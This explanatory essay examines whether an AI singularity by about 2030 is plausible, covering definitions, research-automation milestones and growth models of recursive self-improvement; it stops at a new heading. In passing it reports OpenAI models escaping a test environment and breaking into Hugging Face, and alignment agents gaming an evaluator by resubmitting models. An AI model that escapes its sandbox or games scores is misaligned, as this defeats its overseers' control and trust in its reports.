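# Is an AI Singularity by About 2030 a Plausible Forecast, and How Do Long-Range Scenarios Treat It?

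## What a singularity-style takeoff means

A singularity-style takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that decades of ordinary technical progress fit into months or a few years. The argument is that AI research is mental work, so AI systems that become good enough at it could build better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly futurists and science-fiction writers. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were describing it as near or already under way, and late that year some forecasters expected its early stages within a year or two.

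People who argue about whether a singularity will happen often mean different things by the word. It has three common senses, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The oldest account of a singularity-style takeoff attributes it to machines designing better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The idea is a few years older than the name. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a text Good wrote in 1959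 and finds a forerunner in Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long.

An ultraintelligent machine can, by Good's definition, design better machines than human engineers can. His argument also depends on someone building the first such machine, and on each improvement making the next one easy enough for the process to continue. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, with the gains continuing to halve. Every machine improves on its maker, but the total improvement levels off at about a fifth. Good's passage gives no reason to rule this out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later treated this as a question about reinvestment, asking how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

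Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" for a limit on what people can foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and that "our models must be discarded" at that point. Vinge compared this to the rise of humankind, which no other animal could have anticipated. He listed four routes to the singularity: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI. Vinge credited John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word. In the 1950s, von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", though he apparently meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge did not treat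 the limit as total, since the same essay discusses human extinction and several other outcomes.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Some models of AI progress contain one. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in a time T, and each later doubling takes a fraction b of the time the last one took. The total time for endlessly many doublings is then

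T + bT + b²T + … = T / (1 − b), provided b is less than 1.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, the curve reaches infinity after twelve months when b is 0.5 and after twenty months when b is 0.7. If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. The b = 0.5 case appears in a footnote to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before the date it gives. In the group's simulation, capability levels off near the limits of intelligence.

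Some infinities in these models result only from how a measure is defined. The same group extrapolates a measure called the time horizon, which is roughly the length of the longest coding task for which an employer does better to use the AI than to hire a person. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so by this definition the curve must reach infinity when such an AI arrives, whether or not anything explosive follows.

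Any of these senses can apply without the others. An intelligence explosion could run for two years and then stop at a ceiling, without anything becoming infinite. Plain exponential growth could carry the world past the point where anyone's forecasts work. Brain enhancement could produce Vinge's singularity without Good's ultraintelligent machine. It is clearest to use "intelligence explosion" for Good's feedback loop, "singularity" for a change so fast and large that ordinary extrapolation fails beyond it, and "mathematical singularity" for the mathematical sense.

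### The vocabulary of takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do almost everything a human mind can do. Forecasts can depend heavily on the exact definition. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years between two similar-sounding questions, one about machines outperforming people at every task and the other about machines able to take over every occupation. The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term AGI in favour of narrower ones.

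Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For modeling, the AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of sped-up dog thought would produce one human insight.

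Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable successors, with less and less human input. It comes in degrees. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" RSI for the point at which AI can repeatedly help build its successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not reached that point in August 2026, since people still chose the research goals. The word "self" is misleading, because RSI improves a line of models rather than a single machine that rewrites itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that each improvement loop relies on some automatic signal to stand in for human judgment, so the loop's quality depends on that signal's. RSI also has no definite starting date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants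 this but still finds it useful to speak of a point where RSI has clearly begun in earnest, with humans mostly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Forecasters use "timelines" for the separate question of when takeoff begins. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research group METR, covers only timelines. Takeoff can be fast or slow whether it begins early or late. Forecasts of takeoff speed may not be directly comparable, because some forecasters measure takeoff from the automation of coding and others from the automation of all AI research, which comes later.

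Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its training computation and also finds a method that needs a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. The two factors grow at different speeds because adding computation requires chips, power stations and buildings, while improving algorithms requires ideas and experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore run for a while on software improvements alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

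### Milestones on the way

"Can automate AI research" is still vague, and the AI Futures Project has split it into stages. The stages are defined mostly by whether a company's managers would rather lose their human staff or their AI systems.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still keep all its engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone.

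The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the test from coding to all of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Besides coding, SAR requires research taste, the skill of picking directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

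Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's 2025 model, a system qualifies if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that Americans do remotely. Superintelligence, as defined above, is more capable than TED-AI.

By definition, an AI that meets a later milestone also meets the earlier ones. In the model, a SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, and an AI that beats experts at virtually everything presumably beats them at AI research. Meeting an earlier milestone doesn't guarantee that AI will reach the later ones.

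A company with an Automated Coder can quickly write the code for any experiment, but it still has to work out which experiments are worth running and run them on a limited supply of chips. An experiment whose code takes an hour to write instead of a week may still wait a month for chips. Labor uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, is therefore not the same as how much faster AI itself progresses. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

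The step from SAR to TED-AI leaves a different gap, because a SAR need only be good at AI research. The AI Futures Project admits that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Mowshowitz expects the gap to close quickly, because a company with a SAR can use it to build a TED-AI. That is reasonable, but it depends on how productive the automated research will be, which the definition of SAR does not settle. New ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff after SAR sometimes lasts only months and sometimes stalls until the company gets more chips. Training also adds a delay, since a better algorithm has to be used to train a new model before it improves the AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added this delay to the project's takeoff model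 in August, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

### Was the world "in the singularity" in July 2026?

In a podcast interview released on July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reported the remark for ABC News as a claim that AI had crossed the threshold of improving itself.

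Altman probably meant something looser. He had already written in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), that "the takeoff has started" and that it felt "much less weird than it seems like it should be". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this gradual picture with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for whom the singularity is an unmistakable break. As Altman uses the term, the singularity is a period people can be living in while daily life looks normal.

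Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered within a week in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and they found neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. They accept that AI helps to improve AI systems, but always within a loop that humans started. They also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether machines exceed human intelligence, because the two can't be measured on the same scale.

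Riemer and Peter credit their definition to Vinge, but it is closer to Good's feedback loop combined with Vinge's loss of predictability. Vinge did expect a runaway, but he allowed for routes to it without a self-improving machine. Riemer and Peter are right about fixed settings, but this does little to weaken Good's argument, because his machine designs successors and doesn't need to alter itself. Their better objection is that humans start the loop, which fits Axios's reporting on who sets research goals. Their ladder argument is weaker than it looks, because Good's definition and the milestones above compare people and machines job by job, and neither needs a single scale of intelligence.

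So the two sides hardly contradicted each other. Altman described a period that had begun, while Riemer and Peter correctly denied that a threshold had been crossed. Altman's version is difficult to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, every new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the word in a similarly open-ended way in October, when he called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" in *Import AI 477*, a newsletter issue about AI systems starting to work at the frontier of science (Clark, 2026).

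Altman's usage then shifted. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on December 6, he said the world was "on the eve of the singularity" and described full RSI as a button that nobody had yet pushed. He was again treating the singularity as a threshold, one not yet crossed. A forecast with a year attached needs such a threshold, preferably one as specific as SAR or TED-AI.

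### What a takeoff by 2030 requires

The forecast of a singularity-style takeoff by about 2030 combines five premises, and the chance that all of them hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. Multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake because the premises are linked. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, runs in which AI automates coding early also tend to have a fast takeoff.

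1. AI can do AI research. This has to include the choice and interpretation of experiments as well as the coding.
2. The loop feeds itself. Each round of improvement must bring the next one soon enough that progress accelerates, unlike the line of machines that levels off a fifth above its starting point.
3. Limits do not bind early. Chips, electricity, data and the time that experiments take must leave room for a very large gain before they slow it.
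4. The effects spread. A superintelligence that stayed inside one company's data centre would complete a takeoff in the technical sense, but the world would change only once its work reached laboratories, factories and governments.
5. All this happens in time. A takeoff that starts in 2029 and lasts four years misses the date, and so does one that governments or companies deliberately slow down, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues set aside by forecasting on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

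## Whether AI can do the whole of AI research

The first premise of a takeoff by 2030 must hold for all of AI research. If people must still choose the experiments or interpret the results, research can go only as fast as they do. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI, that he now believed AI research would be automated from end to end. He called this a reluctant view because its implications were so large. By the end of 2026, AI was doing much of the work in some parts of AI research and very little in others.

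### The steps of the work

A research project at an AI company starts when someone chooses a question. Researchers then design an experiment, write the code, run it on the company's chips and judge the result. If the result looks good, someone decides whether to scale the idea up and use it in the next large model, which costs far more than the experiment. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers who expected AI to take over the engineering before it took over the ideas. That is roughly what has happened so far.

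People still choose the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This measure probably understates planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities.

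Agents can design experiments once someone has set the goal. In an Anthropic study described below, they read the literature, ranked several candidate methods and wrote up their first choice as a short paper before testing it.

AI has advanced furthest in writing code, though its performance is uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they scored too close to the maximum for the test to show further progress. Work inside a company is harder. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's figures for November, agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

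Agents are better at looking after experiments once they are running. In the same November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. At Google DeepMind, agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

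AI judges a result better when a number is enough to decide the question. An agent can easily check whether a new method reaches the same test score with less computation. It is harder to tell whether the test measures the right thing, or whether a surprising result comes from a bug. At OpenAI, people decide which ideas and results to pursue and what to scale up.

AI agents need more human help as research tasks get longer. In November, OpenAI's agents working without assistance finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In OpenAI's September figures, the agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher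 by March 2028.

### How companies measure AI's share

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a scale described in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that AI companies do, grouped under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and rated how far AI had automated each one, from 0 to 5.

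At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Epoch AI calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. At level 5, AI does the task with little or no human involvement. So the 26 percent figure does not mean that Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research alone.

The figure also calls for caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which may be too generous or too harsh. The rise from under 1 percent may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was, because the figure counts only work that reaches level 4. If Claude was already close to that level on many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have brought them all up to it at once.

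The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would still take about three-quarters as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. Some tasks might not matter, since AI systems doing research may not need the memos that human researchers write to each other.

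In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug new models. Such systems could be at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so his remark is hard to compare with Anthropic's 26 percent.

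### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI may not need much more judgment than it already has. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 13, 2026) argues that recent progress in mathematics is a preview of what will happen in AI research, and explains why he came to expect superintelligence by 2030.

Patel recalls that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel attributes this success to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Both are most useful on well-scoped problems, where it is clear in advance what would count as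 a solution.

In a passage that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof, but sees hardly any sign yet that it can pose important questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, took a similar view in a September interview with Lisha Li, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026). Litt was impressed by some of the AI results, but thought the models still struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

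Patel largely accepts this description but draws the opposite lesson. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so it can evidently achieve a great deal without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. Patel says that the past decade and a half of progress in deep learning needed little new theory.

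His example is the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that modern language models use. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed the advantages of attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on any part of its input. Attention let them spread training over many chips and carry information across long sequences. A tireless searcher who knew all this work might have combined the ideas sooner.

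The example benefits from hindsight. A searcher in 2015 would have faced a huge number of possible combinations, most of them useless, and would have had to spend computing power testing each one. The comparison with mathematics is also weakest here, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, and a correct proof stays correct. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

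Patel's reply to Ord is good but limited. Someone had to pick the Navier–Stokes problem, but an AI company can set the goal of cheaper training once and leave it in place. The company would still have to choose which of many possible experiments to run on its chips, and AI's success at proving theorems is weak evidence of how well it can make those choices.

### Research with a score to aim at

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, comes close to testing Patel's claim on AI research itself. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The ten included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

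Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator for a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

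A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would score 0.5. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five such tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

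The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. A second comparison is more informative about judgment. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same literature, so this shows only that a human starting point added little on problems that researchers had already studied.

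People had also chosen the failures and the tests in advance, which is an important part of the work. The agents sometimes pursued the score at the expense of the goal. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

In a smaller trial, the same team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. An AI system can therefore do some of the work of training a stronger one, at least when people have decided what to measure.

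### Research without one

Good choices depend on research taste when research has no clear score. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides this into strategic taste, for choosing the problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to approach it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each set, first alone and then in pairs, and could change their scores after discussing their disagreements. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. A model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

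The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77 percent by drawing scores at random from researchers in the other discussion pair and checking how often those scores favoured the same proposal. Agreement was 83 percent when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

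With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which would mean it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

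Models that did well at other work did not reliably score well. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, though, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with unusual but better judgment would score lower. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion and filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

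Anthropic got a more encouraging result from a narrower test, according to gentic.news. Models had to pick the next step in a research session, and the best model's choice beat the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test measured something closer to tactical than to strategic taste, because the session already had a direction.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study from November, points to a different weakness. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas of computer science. The models were fairly good at finding directions researchers were pursuing, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that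 these were poor ideas rather than missed opportunities. The models' success at finding directions does not quite contradict Ord, since a model can learn a field's current directions from its papers without asking a new question.

Poor judgment is most dangerous where mistakes are hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Research aimed at making models more capable has some protection against this, because test results usually show when a method has failed to improve a model.

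For that kind of research, AI may make up for weak taste by trying more ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents could test 150 methods in about 75 hours of one chip's time. No company could test 150 ideas that each needed weeks on thousands of chips. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on problems that only long runs reveal, and they suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed. How much of AI research can be done without human judgment may depend on how well such predictions carry over from small experiments to large ones.

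## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Even if AI could do all of AI research, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Better AI systems would do more research, but earlier systems would already have found the easiest improvements. The second premise of a takeoff by 2030 is that the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. Several recent studies of this question start from an equation in the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth, in which new ideas get harder to find.

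### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a given amount of computation. Let R be research input, which in a laboratory staffed by people is roughly the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

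Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Doubling efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because it adds researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The net effect depends on the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the boost from automation fades.

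Researchers can estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, from the period when people did the research. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

### Ten doublings at three speeds

Suppose that β is 1, so r equals λ, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 times if λ is 1.2 and 1.15 times if λ is 0.8.

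| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (32-fold) | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 17 months | 30 months | 61 months |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 22 months | 60 months | 303 months |

The tenth doubling takes less than a month with r at 1.2 and more than ten months with r at 0.8. But after the first six months, efficiency has doubled about 2.2 times in the fastest case and 1.9 times in the slowest, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns for a similar reason that gains over a few generations do not imply lasting acceleration.

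An r below 1 rules out a runaway, but it can still allow nearly three years of unusually fast progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that efficiency has tripled each year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. With r at 0.8, each of the first seven doublings would take about that long or less, so efficiency would rise 128-fold in 33 months, compared with 53 months at the old pace. Only after that would progress be slower than it was when people did the research and companies added staff and chips every year.

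The example exaggerates the contrast in one respect. Its λ of 1.2 is above the usual limit of 1, although such a value could describe AI researchers that become smarter as well as more numerous. An r of 1.2 could also come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, in which case ten doublings would take 22 months. With the same β and a λ of 0.4, r would be 0.8 and ten doublings would take 42 months. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on r, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

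### Acceleration without a singularity

With r at 1.2, the curve in the example reaches infinity after about 23 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects some limit to stop progress before then, but argues that the equation could still be a good guide to a very large gain.

Ord also shows that progress can accelerate without ever reaching infinity. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, many improvements have to wait for a company to train and deploy a new model. Ord calls the time one cycle of self-improvement takes the generation time. Suppose every generation takes six months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After two years, efficiency would be 32,768 times its starting level. This is far faster than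 exponential growth, but efficiency would still be finite on any date because only a finite number of generations could have finished by then.

The curve reaches infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving the generation time at each step would be enough. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on would not be, because their total length grows without limit. In Ord's analysis, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Even enormous gains can't produce a mathematical singularity unless the generation time shrinks fast enough, and if it does, small, equal gains can be sufficient.

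Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could keep shortening the loop indefinitely, because training time would eventually reach some minimum. He therefore treats acceleration without a mathematical singularity as the default. This is a useful correction to the models, but it gives little reason to expect a mild takeoff, because a 32,768-fold gain in two years would probably still count as a singularity in the sense of change too fast for ordinary extrapolation.

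### What the estimates show

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the earliest of the current estimates of r in a 2024 study of the returns to software research. Their best data were for computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews their work, calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for possible runaway growth.

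In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a paper for Forethought, a research organisation, that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. They compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research input had grown. Davidson and Houlden then simulated the explosion itself in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's earlier estimates, so the two are not independent evidence.

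*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses two measures of research input. The first is the number of published papers in each field. The second combines OpenAI's spending on computation, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, with its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computation, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency roughly tripled. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives an r of about 0.96, close to half the estimate for language models based on paper counts.

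The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). Tadepalli argues that the efficiency of running models matters more than the efficiency of training them, because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Most earlier work measured training efficiency. Tadepalli's main data are the falling prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli pools this estimate with three others based on training.

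| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | None |
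| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are close to 1, and most of the ranges include it. This is awkward because the prediction changes at 1. The agreement is also weaker than it looks because the studies share data. Cunningham and colleagues reach an r of 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input, both of which triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted, which would give an r of about 2.1 by the same calculation.

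Even an accurate value of r would apply only if AI did all the research. People still do much of it, so research input does not yet double whenever software efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look at how much a better model adds to research today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their calculation, each one-point gain would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

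The actual increase is estimated at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. In the growth equation, each doubling of efficiency has multiplied research effort by about 1.5, short of the doubling needed to reach the threshold. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the early models presumably added much less than the recent ones, so the latest models could be above the threshold even though the average is below it.

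In a METR research note (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration a very loose first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is better evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining than that it will not become so.

Tadepalli questions a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, the standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, which divides research into tasks, an explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. It must also become efficient enough at the tasks it already does, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

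Tadepalli measures the first kind of progress using METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting returns of 3.45 comfortably meet the first condition, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty, which may not hold for choosing research questions.

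Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of them. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their software is becoming more efficient.

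### Why the past may be a poor guide

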